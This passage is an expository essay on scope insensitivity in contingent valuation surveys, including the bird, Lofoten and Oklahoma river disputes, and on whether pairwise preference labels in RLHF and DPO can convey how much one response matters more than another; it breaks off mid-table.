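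Allowing for diminishing value improved the p-values but left the payments almost unchanged. It replaced four separate estimates with one smooth curve, which estimated the same pattern more precisely. Most of the other adjustments did little to increase sensitivity. People who believed the survey would have consequences offered more for every size of spill, but the gap between sizes grew only in proportion to the amounts offered. Higher-income households were no more sensitive than the whole sample, which is evidence against limited budgets as the explanation here. The warm-glow adjustment raised the elasticity without improving either p-value.

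In the baseline analysis, Lopes and Kipperberg assumed that people's maximum payments followed a normal distribution. When they dropped that assumption, the estimates for the four spills were 1,141, 1,138, 1,124 and 1,327 kroner. Payments rose by 16 percent, instead of 72 percent, for eighty times as much soiled coast. Even the baseline elasticity of 0.27 somewhat overstates how much payments respond to the size of the spill, because they measured percentage changes from the midpoint between the two spills, which gives higher figures over such a wide range. A constant elasticity of about 0.12 would account for the baseline rise from 1,086 to 1,869 kroner.

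The baseline also depends on dropping 354 people, a quarter of the sample, who gave only reasons that the researchers considered invalid. Some of these people said that the tax was about what they usually gave to charity, or that they would pay for any good environmental purpose. These are exactly the respondents whom the attitude account describes, so dropping them was bound to make the remaining sample look more like people who weigh quantities. When they were included, the p-value for the smallest and largest spills rose to 0.03, the average over all pairs rose to 0.25, and the elasticities fell.

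Lopes and Kipperberg conclude that a failed scope test does not by itself make a study invalid. They suggest that Norwegians may regard Lofoten as spoiled once any serious spill reaches it, so the size of the spill matters less. That is a reasonable view of a treasured place, but the survey did not ask people whether they held it.

### Explanations chosen after the answers

Lopes and Kipperberg found 13 explanations for insensitivity in the literature. With so many, a defender of these surveys can nearly always explain a failed test, and can often find an analysis in which the test succeeds.

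Carson's treatment of another survey shows how easily this happens. Schkade and his colleague John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The means for the three quantities were $84, $62 and $122, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.42). Carson removed the two largest answers, and the means became $54, $62 and $88, the order that economic theory predicts. He also ran a one-sided test for an increase in the logarithm of the payments, which was significant at the 5 percent level, and he lists the study among those with significant scope effects.

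Each of these choices is defensible, since a few huge answers can distort a mean in such small groups, logarithms suit skewed data, and theory predicts an increase. But Schkade and Payne's analysis was defensible too, and Carson chose his after seeing that they had found no effect. The same answers can therefore be used to support either side. Some results depend less on such choices. In a study of water quality, Whitehead and his colleagues reached the same conclusion about scope whether or not they included protesters and outliers. Lopes and Kipperberg also deserve credit for publishing the adjustments that did not help.

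Defenders can avoid the problem by choosing an explanation before collecting new answers. Hanemann did something close to this in 2008, when he repeated the bird survey in a shopping mall with percentages that were easier to tell apart. He told one group that 1 percent of the bird population was at stake and another that 10 percent was. Carson reports a sizeable and statistically significant difference in what the two groups would pay. This supports the view that the original wording hid the difference in scale, but it does not show that people respond to the number of birds when the share of the population remains tiny.

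### Rainforest on video and in virtual reality

Chung registered his hypotheses before collecting data, which protects his main tests from the same criticism. He thought people might be insensitive to scope because text and still pictures give them a poor idea of a distant ecosystem. Between December 2024 and April 2025, he showed participants in a London laboratory a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon. Some watched it as a video on a tablet, while others wore a virtual reality headset in a room heated to 32°C, with high humidity and the smell of rain on soil. Both versions ended with satellite views of the areas that two conservation programmes would protect, one covering 20 percent of the forest and the other 50 percent.

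Everyone then said what they would give to each programme. Half of the participants made hypothetical donations. The others knew that they would really have to pay one of the two amounts they named, chosen at random. After exclusions, 246 people remained, with these mean donations:

| Presentation and donation | 20 percent protected | 50 percent protected |
|---|---|---|
| Video, hypothetical | £10.34 | £17.53 |
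| Video, real | £2.27 | £3.56 |
| Virtual reality, hypothetical | £12.00 | £21.35 |
| Virtual reality, real | £2.33 | £4.03 |

The mean of real and hypothetical donations combined rose from £6.27 to £10.49 after the video and from £7.20 to £12.76 after virtual reality. The elasticities were 0.576 and 0.588, and the difference between the formats was not significant. Chung concludes that the cheaper video is good enough for most surveys.

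People gave only about a fifth as much when they had to pay, but they still gave substantially more for the larger programme. Their sensitivity to scope was therefore more than a free way to appear consistent, although they may still have been paying for moral satisfaction.

The study can't show that better pictures remove insensitivity, because Chung had no comparison group that read only text. In the virtual reality group, people who felt more strongly that they were in the rainforest distinguished more between the programmes. Those with the lowest rating gave almost the same for both, while those with the highest gave about £7 more for the larger one. But people who concentrate harder may both feel more immersed and notice the percentages more. More importantly, every participant had seen both programmes before naming an amount. If each person had seen only one, those asked to protect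 20 percent of the forest might have offered as much as those asked to protect 50 percent.

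## How strongly payments should respond to quantity

A large enough survey can pass a scope test even if people offer barely more for a larger quantity. With at least twice as many shoppers, the bird study might have counted as a success for contingent valuation, though the answers would have been just as strange. Critics and defenders therefore also disagree about how much more people should offer for more of a good, which is harder to settle than whether they offer more at all.

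How strongly payments respond to quantity affects which policy officials should choose. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues point out in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (2021) that if a policy's benefits did not depend on how much it provided, officials should choose the cheapest version. If an agency took at face value the averages of $80 for saving 2,000 birds and $88 for saving 200,000, it would save the additional 198,000 only if doing so cost $8 a household or less.

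### What the government panel asked for

Both camps still cite the standard that Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) set in their *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, was writing the rules on oil-spill damages. The panel named five faults, any one of which would lead it to judge a survey's findings unreliable, including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". It also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers.

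Arrow and colleagues reasoned that people should pay somewhat more for more of a good thing unless they already have enough. The extra payment may shrink as the quantity grows, but it should not usually shrink very abruptly. The bird study looked bad by this standard, because people offered a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and next to nothing for the rest. Arrow and colleagues knew of the objection that the percentages had made the three programmes look alike, but they still thought the answers raised serious questions about rationality. They did not say how large a response would have been adequate.

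Four of the six panel members returned to the subject in 1994, in comments on the government's proposed rules. In a passage that Dugstad and colleagues quote, the panel members wrote that they would have chosen different words if they had meant statistical measurability. They said that "plausible" would have been better than "adequate", and that a survey is unreliable if its estimates are "implausibly unresponsive to the scope of the insult". They added that implausibility is "a judgment call, and cannot be tested in a context-free manner".

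This clarification means that a small p-value is not enough, but it gives no numerical threshold to use instead. In its 1993 report, the panel had suggested one way to help people judge size. The government would produce standard valuations for a few reference oil spills, from small to large. Surveys could then ask whether people would pay more to prevent a new spill than a reference spill, and which reference spill's figure their amount would be closer to. The panel thought surveys were better at measuring relative demand than absolute demand.

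### Scope elasticity

Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed using scope elasticity to judge whether a response is large enough to matter economically. An elasticity of 0 means that payments do not respond to quantity, and an elasticity of 1 means that they rise in proportion to it. If the elasticity is the same over the whole range, two payments $W_1$ and $W_2$ for quantities $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ give

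$$E = \frac{\ln(W_2/W_1)}{\ln(Q_2/Q_1)}$$

For the bird study this is

$$E = \frac{\ln(88/80)}{\ln(200{,}000/2{,}000)} = \frac{0.095}{4.605} \approx 0.02$$

At that elasticity, doubling the number of birds raises the payment by about 1.4 percent. The team's adjusted estimates are a little higher, at 0.04 in their preferred version and 0.09 in the logarithmic one.

Lopes and Kipperberg measured percentage changes from the midpoint instead. The two formulas nearly agree when the quantities are close together, but they diverge badly over a hundredfold range. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80, the elasticities below imply these payments for saving 200,000:

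| Scope elasticity | Payment, constant elasticity | Payment, midpoint formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $80 |
| 0.02 | $88 | $83 |
| 0.2 | $201 | $119 |
| 0.5 | $800 | $234 |
| 1 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

Anyone who proposes a minimum elasticity therefore has to specify the formula. The Lofoten survey's elasticity is 0.27 by the midpoint formula and 0.12 by the other, so it would meet a minimum of 0.2 only by the midpoint formula.

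### Why there is no agreed minimum

Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) reviewed external scope tests in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, written for a book critical of contingent valuation. According to Whitehead (2024), they suggested 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds. He objects in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* that neither number has an objective justification, and Dugstad and colleagues also call the 0.2 cutoff ad hoc. BP, the oil company responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, funded most of the book. Whitehead had worked on a damage study for the State of Florida after the same spill.

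Whitehead's own 2016 paper gives ranges, not a cutoff. He simulated many possible relationships between quantity and payment and calculated the elasticity for each. When payments rose with quantity in a straight line, 95 percent of the elasticities lay between 0.630 and 0.998. When the line could curve, the range was 0.177 to 0.971. These figures describe the relationships he chose to simulate, so they cannot show that a real population with an elasticity of 0.1 is unreasonable.

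Economic theory gives only wide limits. Under Amiran and Hagen's assumptions, the elasticity of payment with respect to quantity can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when market goods can easily make up for a loss of environmental quality, and near 0 when they can't.

A single minimum elasticity is hard to defend, as the household in the previous section shows. That household would never pay more than $100 however many birds it saved. Its elasticity at $n$ birds is $200/(n + 200)$, which is 0.5 at 200 birds, 0.09 at 2,000 and 0.01 at 20,000. Its preferences never change, but it would pass or fail a minimum of 0.2 depending on which quantities the researcher asked about. To use a minimum sensibly, a researcher would need to know roughly where people start to have enough, which is usually one of the things the survey is meant to measure.

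A high elasticity can also be an artefact of the analysis. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in several features, including cost. Researchers often assume that each extra unit of a feature adds the same value, which forces the elasticity to be exactly 1 whatever the respondents think. Four of the ten environmental studies that Dugstad and colleagues reviewed made this assumption. Another four estimated a separate value for each level, and three of these implied elasticities below 1 and one above it. In their own survey on renewable energy in Norway, Dugstad and colleagues found elasticities between 0.13 and 0.58, all of which they considered plausible.

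So economists who know this literature well disagree about values between 0.1 and 0.2. The bird study's 0.02 is far below all of these figures and meets only the theoretical minimum.

### Adding up the parts

The adding-up test doesn't require a threshold because it compares people's answers with each other. Suppose a household would pay $70 to clean the upper half of a river and $100 to clean all of it. Once the upper half is clean and the household has paid its $70, cleaning the lower half should be worth the remaining $30 to it.

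The order is essential. If researchers asked the same household about the lower half while the upper half was still dirty, it might also say $70, since one clean stretch is about as good for swimming as another. The two answers would then add up to $140, although the household has been perfectly consistent. This is the ordinary embedding that Carson described: the first stretch partly substitutes for the second and uses up some of the household's money. A proper test therefore has to tell people that the earlier part is already in place and that they are already paying for it. (The sum is exact only if they have paid the most they would have been willing to pay. If the first stretch cost them less, they have money left over and may offer slightly more for the second.)

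The test would distinguish diminishing value from insensitivity in the bird survey. If $80 and $88 are real values, people who have already paid $80 to save the first 2,000 birds should offer only about $8 to save the other 198,000. If they offered another $80, they would be paying $160 in total for the same 200,000 birds, and diminishing value could not explain the difference from $88. Desvousges's team did not ask the shoppers what they would pay for the additional birds.

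Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, credits the adding-up test to Diamond, who described it in 1996 using a river basin in Montana. One group would value a partial cleanup, and another would value a complete one. The government would tell a third group that it had already committed to the partial cleanup, at a stated cost to them, and ask what they would pay to complete it. Diamond expected the first and third groups' answers to add up almost exactly to the second group's.

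Passing the adding-up test would show that a survey's answers are consistent, but not that payments respond strongly to quantity. Answers of $80, $8 and $88 add up, but the elasticity is only 0.02. This is a good reason to accept Whitehead's argument that the test can check whether answers are valid but can't measure the size of the response.

### The dispute over Oklahoma's rivers

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, reviewed the published scope tests and found only three studies that let them judge the size of the response. In their view, payments responded too weakly in all three. The most important, a 2009 damage assessment by David Chapman and colleagues about water quality in the Illinois River system and Tenkiller Lake in Oklahoma, had passed the ordinary scope test. Desvousges, Mathews and Train inferred what people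 would pay for the difference between the study's two programmes, and argued that diminishing value and substitution could not explain how small that amount was.

Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misread the scenarios. They concluded that the critics' criteria could not be applied to their study, as was true of the large majority of studies. If they are right, the study did not fail the criteria, but the criteria also do not show that its response was large enough.

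By then the critics had published their own test. In 2015, with funding from BP, they adapted the Oklahoma questionnaire for an online survey in which separate groups valued either the whole programme or one of its four parts. The values for the four parts added up to $610, compared with $201 for the whole. On its face, this is a clear failure and much more damaging than a low elasticity, because people appeared to value the same cleanup three times as highly when it was divided into parts.

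Whitehead objected that the survey had not told people that the earlier parts were already in place and paid for. If so, people were pricing each part as if it were the only one, and the sum should have exceeded the whole. The critics had used a simulation to try to correct for the money people would already have spent, and found that the correction made little difference. Whitehead thought the simulation left out substitution between the parts. The critics later answered that their questionnaire did tell people the earlier parts were in place and paid for. Whitehead says he asked for the questionnaire twice and did not receive it, so his objection rests partly on the original Oklahoma version.

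His other objection was that the data were poor. Each person voted at one of six prices, and for the whole programme support rose from 61 percent at $45 to 69 percent at $80, when it should have fallen. The critics had used the Turnbull method, which smooths out such reversals and then gives a cautious estimate. It treats someone who would pay $80 but not $125, for example, as willing to pay exactly $80. Whitehead tried three other methods:

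| Method | Sum of parts minus whole | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Turnbull, as in the 2015 study | $409 | Yes |
| Mean, negative values allowed | $168 | No |
| Mean, negative values excluded | $680 | Yes |
| Median from a logarithmic model | $187 | No |

He concluded that the negative result was not robust. But in every row the values of the parts sum to more than the value of the whole, and a non-significant difference in noisy data is weak evidence that the parts add up to the whole. The two favourable results also have problems. One comes from a model in which the second part of the cleanup had a negative value, and the other adds medians, although the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians.

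Whitehead's comment appeared in a journal in 2020, and Desvousges, Mathews and Train replied with a list of 12 mistakes. In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) admitted one, which he called embarrassing. He had checked whether two confidence intervals overlapped when he should have tested the difference between the estimates. He then recalculated the intervals using a method that allows them to be asymmetric. The estimate for the whole programme was $434, with a new interval from $234 to $2,062. The parts summed to $1,114, which lies inside that interval, so he argued that the data could not reject adding up. The same estimates had failed his own test in 2017, so the result depends on how the uncertainty is calculated.

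Whitehead is more convincing when he says that the data are too imprecise for any test of this kind. The critics had about 33 respondents at each price for each version, while the original Oklahoma survey had 182 for one version and 91 for the other. For the whole programme, the estimate from the original data is $279, with an interval from $245 to $328. But if he is right about the imprecision, the 2015 survey also can't support a claim that adding up succeeded.

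The critics had a good reply to the complaint about quality. They counted 15 data sets from Whitehead's own papers and found that support sometimes rose with the price in 12 of them. If those data were typical, they argued, the problem was widespread. *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), a blog post by an economist who has also found scope problems, quotes this count. It treats the 2020 reply as the end of the argument and does not discuss Whitehead's 2024 answer that the severity of such problems matters more than their presence. When he ranked 20 data sets by the width of their intervals, four of the critics' five fell in the worse half, although one of his own ranked worst. The blog post also describes the adding-up test as a comparison between the whole and parts valued alone, a version that a consistent person can fail.

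### Counting passes and failures

The pass rates in reviews of scope tests are hard to interpret. Whitehead reports that Desvousges, Mathews and Train classed little more than a third of the studies they reviewed in 2012 as passes, and put studies with both significant and insignificant results in a mixed category. That category penalises researchers who publish several analyses. One of Whitehead's own papers counted as a pass only because a referee called its extra analyses "nonsense" and the editor agreed, so only one successful analysis was published. This counts against the mixed category, but it also suggests that some published passes are less reliable than they look.

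*A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying the same methods to every study. It reanalyzes 120 reconstructed data sets from 51 studies that asked people a single yes-or-no question about a stated cost. The data allowed 52 comparisons between groups in which theory predicts the direction of the difference, but only nine were scope tests. With a standard estimate of the mean that excludes negative values, five of those nine showed no significant difference even at the 10 percent level.

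Nine tests are too few to establish a general pass rate, and the results varied a lot with the choice of method. Of all 52 comparisons, which also covered health risks, payment schedules and real versus hypothetical payments, 37 percent were significant with that estimate and 73 percent with another common method. Whitehead and colleagues warn against relying on a single method and say their results should not be taken as a judgment on contingent valuation. They looked only at statistical significance, so their results do not show whether the scope tests that passed had plausible elasticities.

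### What would persuade each side

The critics want more adding-up tests, or other methods that can assess the size of a response. By that standard, the strongest evidence for contingent valuation would be a careful survey in which people priced the parts in order and the total came close to the value of the whole. This is hard for respondents, who must imagine that a programme already exists, that they are already paying for it, and that they are now considering an addition. Whitehead notes that laboratory researchers have struggled to impose the adding-up condition even for ordinary market goods. If people are inconsistent about things they buy in shops, a failure with rivers would not show that environmental surveys are uniquely defective. A court would still have to choose between the $201 and the $610.

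Whitehead does not think any one result should be decisive. He cites Randall, who observed that much of the debate after the Exxon Valdez spill was a search for a "critical test" that would vindicate or discredit the method. Whitehead sees the adding-up test as the latest candidate. He would rather judge elasticities case by case and let evidence accumulate over many studies. This approach fits the panel's 1994 clarification, but it makes the method hard to refute, because almost any elasticity between 0 and 1 can be plausible in some case.

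A better version of the 2015 experiment could narrow the disagreement. Whitehead suggests that using Diamond's three groups instead of five might have given the critics large enough samples. If the third group clearly understood that the first part was already in place and paid for, and the values of the parts still added up to three times the value of the whole, defenders could no longer blame substitution or noise. If the values of the parts added up to the value of the whole, critics would have to explain why people who were only expressing an attitude had priced the remainder correctly.

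## The case that binary comparisons cannot rank improvements by importance

Unlike the shoppers in the bird survey, someone who compares two chatbot responses cannot record how large the difference is. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this limitation alone can cause training to produce the wrong model, even if every rater is attentive and every label is correct.

### One large improvement against two small ones

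Their example compares two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 on some scale of value. Model B does slightly better on the other two, with tidier spelling and style, and each of those improvements is worth 0.2.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | A wins |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 | B wins |
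| Third prompt | B | 0.2 | B wins |
| All three | A | 99.6 | B wins, two to one |

Nothing in these three labels would lead a reward model to score the medical responses further apart than the other pairs. If all three gaps are equal, B gets the higher total score. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a general tendency for training on comparisons to favour a high median performance over a high average. Here A's median advantage over B is −0.2, while its average advantage is about 33.

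*Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes early projects that reduced eight-point marks to a binary signal. It also reports that in 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used crowdworkers' ratings of preference strength only to drop the weakest preferences, and gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight. A developer that kept the ratings can reverse that decision, but Whitfill and Slocum are concerned with datasets that never contained such ratings.

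### Two developers with identical data

According to their theorem, no training algorithm restricted to choices between responses to the same prompt is guaranteed to find the best available model, however many comparisons it uses. Every such algorithm fails for some combination of preferences and available models.

"Best" here means best in the eyes of a single developer, so the difficulty is not that people disagree. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preferences between whole models meet four standard conditions of consistency. They show that the developer then ranks models by a sum over prompts $x$ and responses $y$:

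$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

In this formula, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that model $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is what that response is worth to the developer. A pairwise label shows only which of two values of $r$ is larger for the same prompt. Multiplying all the values for one prompt by a thousand would make that prompt count for a thousand times as much in the sum without changing any label.

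Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and Model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons. One runs a health service and values the better dose answer at 100 and the better poem at 1, so it prefers Model 1. The other sells greeting cards to customers who rarely ask about drugs. It values the better dose answer at 1 and the better poem at 5, so it prefers Model 2.

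Careful raters working for either developer would produce the same labels. An algorithm that receives only those labels has the same input in both cases and must return the same model. Model 1 would fail the card company, Model 2 would fail the health service, and picking at random would fail each of them some of the time. The argument makes no assumption about how the algorithm works, so it applies to RLHF, DPO, and methods that adjust for preference strength but estimate that strength with a reward model trained on binary comparisons.

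The weakness comes from comparing responses one prompt at a time, not from binary answers as such. If someone asked the health service which of the two models it preferred, a single binary answer would settle the matter. In a yes-or-no valuation survey, the stated cost links different goods, but ordinary pairwise labels contain no question that links one prompt to another. Asking about whole models would provide that link, but Whitfill and Slocum think a labeler might need weeks to decide between two large chatbots.

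### When prompts compete

If a third model gave both the better dose and the better poem, the two developers would choose it, and the labels would be enough to identify it. The theorem therefore matters only when no available model is best on every prompt.

Whitfill and Slocum give two reasons to expect this. Training keeps a model close to its starting point, so changing its responses to one prompt more leaves less room to change its responses to others. A network with a fixed number of weights also can't represent every combination of responses, and a change to the weights that improves one answer may make another worse.

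An experiment on mathematics problems shows that changing only the weight on each prompt can change which abilities improve. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model to get at least one correct answer in eight attempts. For any single problem, this goal pushes the model in the same direction as the goal of answering correctly on the first attempt, and the two differ only in the weight they give each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the eight-attempt goal gives it a weight of $8(1-p)^7$, which is about 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10 percent of the time and almost zero for one it solves 90 percent of the time.

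The two goals are therefore related like the two developers, who agree about every prompt and differ only in the weights. Over five training runs, the average share of test problems solved within eight attempts rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent, while accuracy on a single attempt fell from 70.1 to 67.7 percent. These changes are modest, and the experiment involved no preference labels because a program checked the answers. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a related effect in this kind of training. As a model learned to solve some problems, it became less confident in correct solutions to others, even though its average accuracy improved.

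### Prompts that get worse during preference training

Whitfill and Slocum looked for competition between prompts in preference training by tracking the loss on 100 validation prompts during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but on 27 percent of the prompts it ended higher than it started. They conclude that standard training already makes tradeoffs between prompts, without any information about which tradeoffs are worth making.

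The DPO loss for one pair of responses shows what a rise means:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is the scaling factor, and $h$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Before training, $h$ is zero, so every pair has the same loss of about 0.69. If a pair's loss is higher after training, the model has shifted towards the rejected response, although it may still be unlikely to produce that response.

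A figure of 27 percent is not unusual. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on one objective at a time, using four public preference datasets. They then measured the share of held-out pairs on which the model had shifted towards the chosen response, both for the objective they had trained and for another one from the same dataset:

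| Dataset | Trained objective | Improved, trained objective | Improved, other objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0% | 38.1% (helpfulness) |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1% | 41.1% (harmlessness) |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | 51.2% (coherence) |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0% | 45.3% (verbosity) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6% | 51.4% (helpfulness) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3% | 73.5% (harmlessness) |
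| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1% | 84.3% (honesty) |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4% | 85.8% (instruction following) |

Even for the trained objective, between 4 and 34 percent of pairs failed to improve.

But a pair can get worse without any trade-off. The model did not train on the validation pairs, so it may have generalised badly to some of them. Some labels may also be wrong. When Whitfill and Slocum compared their labelers on a small set of examples, the labelers agreed only about 67 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. If a label favours the worse response, a model that has learned well should have a higher loss on it. To establish a trade-off, someone would have to train the model until those 27 prompts improved and see whether others then got worse.

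The last column of the table is better evidence. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, training for harmlessness moved the model the wrong way on most of the helpfulness pairs. When Bhandari and colleagues then trained the same model for helpfulness, the share of improved helpfulness pairs rose to 57.8 percent, while the share for harmlessness fell from 67.0 to 61.4 percent. The model ended up better than it began on both objectives, but worse on each than a model trained for that objective alone. Part of the shortfall may come from training in stages, since the second stage used no harmlessness data.

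On UltraFeedback, improving either objective also improved the other, so a developer could pursue both without knowing which mattered more. Bhandari and colleagues also found little sign that the objectives pulled the model's weights in opposite directions, even on HH-RLHF. How often prompts compete appears to depend on what the developer is training for. But the clearest competition in these results is between helpfulness and harmlessness, where the size of a harm is most likely to matter.

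### How much the theorem proves

An algorithm might find the best model in nearly every real case even if it cannot do so in every conceivable one. If the model that avoids dangerous errors also tends to write better answers in general, it will win most comparisons. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's own experiments, DPO with binary labels favoured the model that labelers preferred 83 percent of the time.

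Failing to pick the best model may also matter little if the chosen one is nearly as good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, though for a separate problem, raters who disagree with each other. Comparisons can't reliably identify the response with the highest average value to those raters, but under some assumptions about how people choose, they can limit how far training falls short of that value.

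With error-free labels the shortfall can be large, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove using the theory of elections. They treat prompts as voters and a model's possible ways of answering as candidates. These numbers fit an example of theirs:

| Way of answering | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
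| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total but isn't the best answer to any single prompt, and it loses to A on two of the three. If a model can't tell the prompts apart, and so has to answer them all the same way, standard RLHF will choose A. Zhao and colleagues prove that every training method based on comparisons can fail this way, even with unlimited error-free labels. In the worst case, the best available model is better than the chosen one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways of answering.

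This is still a worst case, and it requires far more prompts than the model can handle individually. But Zhao and colleagues suggest a realistic candidate for C, the habit of going back to check one's reasoning. It makes most answers a little longer for no benefit and occasionally prevents a mistake. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not, and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the rater. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. But because both answers were always correct, the test left out the cases in which checking prevents a mistake, some of which would appear in a real dataset.

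Developers can also use information that the theorem's algorithm doesn't have. They can give medical prompts extra weight, or train a separate reward model for safety, without asking raters for anything new. This would fix the example of the medical error and the two small improvements. It would help less within a topic, because an answer to a medical question can contain either a fatal dose or a clumsy sentence.

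The theorem does not depend on the psychology of raters, so evidence that they notice the size of a harm would not weaken it. Better-informed raters would choose the wrong response less often, but their labels would still not show how much each choice mattered. The theorem also gives no reason to think that raters could state those amounts accurately if asked.

The proof depends most on the assumption that each label is a fixed verdict. A developer who slightly prefers one response chooses it every time, just as they would if the other response were lethal. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) had already proved, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, that the best behaviour can be impossible to determine from fixed verdicts. They also showed that an algorithm that can request the same comparison repeatedly can learn behaviour close to the best if choices are partly random and the chance of choosing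 the better response rises with the size of its advantage in a known way.

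## The case that choice frequencies reveal magnitude, and what a reward model learns from them

Real raters are less consistent than the impossibility theorem assumes. Someone comparing two nearly equal responses may pick one today and the other tomorrow, but hardly anyone would prefer a response that ignores the question. If raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, the share who choose one shows roughly how much better it is than the other.

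The idea that choice frequencies reveal magnitude is much older than chatbots. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces models of choice probabilities back to Thurstone in 1927, Bradley and Terry in 1952, and Luce in 1959. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), a paper on software that helps people make decisions, states that a larger difference in value makes people more likely to choose the higher-valued option, and that this difference can be interpreted as intensity of preference.

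### From a share of choices to a score gap

Let $p$ be the share of comparisons that the better response wins, and $g$ the gap between the two scores. The Bradley-Terry formula can be turned round to give the gap:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{g} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training arrives at the same gap. If the response wins $k$ of $n$ comparisons, training looks for the $g$ that makes this record most probable, which means maximising

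$$k \ln \sigma(g) + (n-k)\ln(1-\sigma(g))$$

The slope of this expression, $k - n\sigma(g)$, is zero when $\sigma(g) = k/n$, so the best-fitting gap is the one that predicts the observed share. An even split gives a gap of 0, 90 percent agreement gives 2.2, 99 percent gives 4.6, and 99.9 percent gives 6.9. Once mistakes are rare, making them ten times rarer adds about 2.3 to the gap.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that if one person could compare every pair of responses many times, the fitted scores would approach that person's utilities, meaning how much each response is worth to them. All the scores might still be too high or too low by the same amount. The person's utilities have to stay fixed, their mistakes have to follow the logistic curve, and each repeat has to be a fresh judgment, because repeating a remembered answer adds no information.

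*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the unknown shift can differ from one prompt to the next. This doesn't affect comparisons between models, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt adds the same amount to every model's total. The gaps between responses remain comparable across prompts. If the health service and the greeting-card company from the previous section labelled their own data, they would agree on every verdict but make mistakes at different rates, and an algorithm could use those rates to tell them apart. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a general version of this result, that if people choose by a rule of this kind and can see everything relevant, the full set of choice probabilities is enough to determine the best behaviour.

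A rater who makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than one who never does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves this for comparisons between sequences of actions, but adds that many other kinds of noise lack this property. If raters hit the wrong button one time in ten whatever the size of the gap, every gap is estimated as ln 9, or about 2.2.

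Choice frequencies can distinguish a clear preference from a coin toss, but even with the right kind of noise, they can't measure large gaps in value. The health service valued the better dose answer at 100 and the better poem at 1. Suppose its raters pick the better poem 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. A gap of 100 would then mean one mistake in about $10^{43}$ comparisons of the dose answers. A thousand comparisons without a mistake would fit a gap of 10 almost as well as a gap of 100.

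### Noticing a difference and caring about it

Choice frequencies measure how easily raters can tell two responses apart. This may not match how much the difference matters, as the spelling slip and the dangerous medical advice showed. Suppose that 90 percent of raters reject the worse response whether it would do 1 unit of harm or 1,000. These raters are blind to magnitude, and the reward gap is 2.2 in both cases. If two models are identical except that one fixes three 1-unit flaws, each on a different prompt, and the other prevents the 1,000-unit harm, the first gains 6.6 points of reward and the second gains 2.2. Training therefore favors the first model, even though it prevents much less harm.

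Total blindness is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that the odds of rejecting the worse response rise in proportion to its harm, from 9 to 1 for a harm of 1 unit to 9,000 to 1 for a harm of 1,000. The gap then grows with the logarithm of the harm:

| Harm of the worse response | Blind raters: share rejecting it | Blind raters: gap | Logarithmic raters: share rejecting it | Logarithmic raters: gap | Gap proportional to harm |
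|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.2 | 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.2 | 98.9% | 4.5 | 22 |
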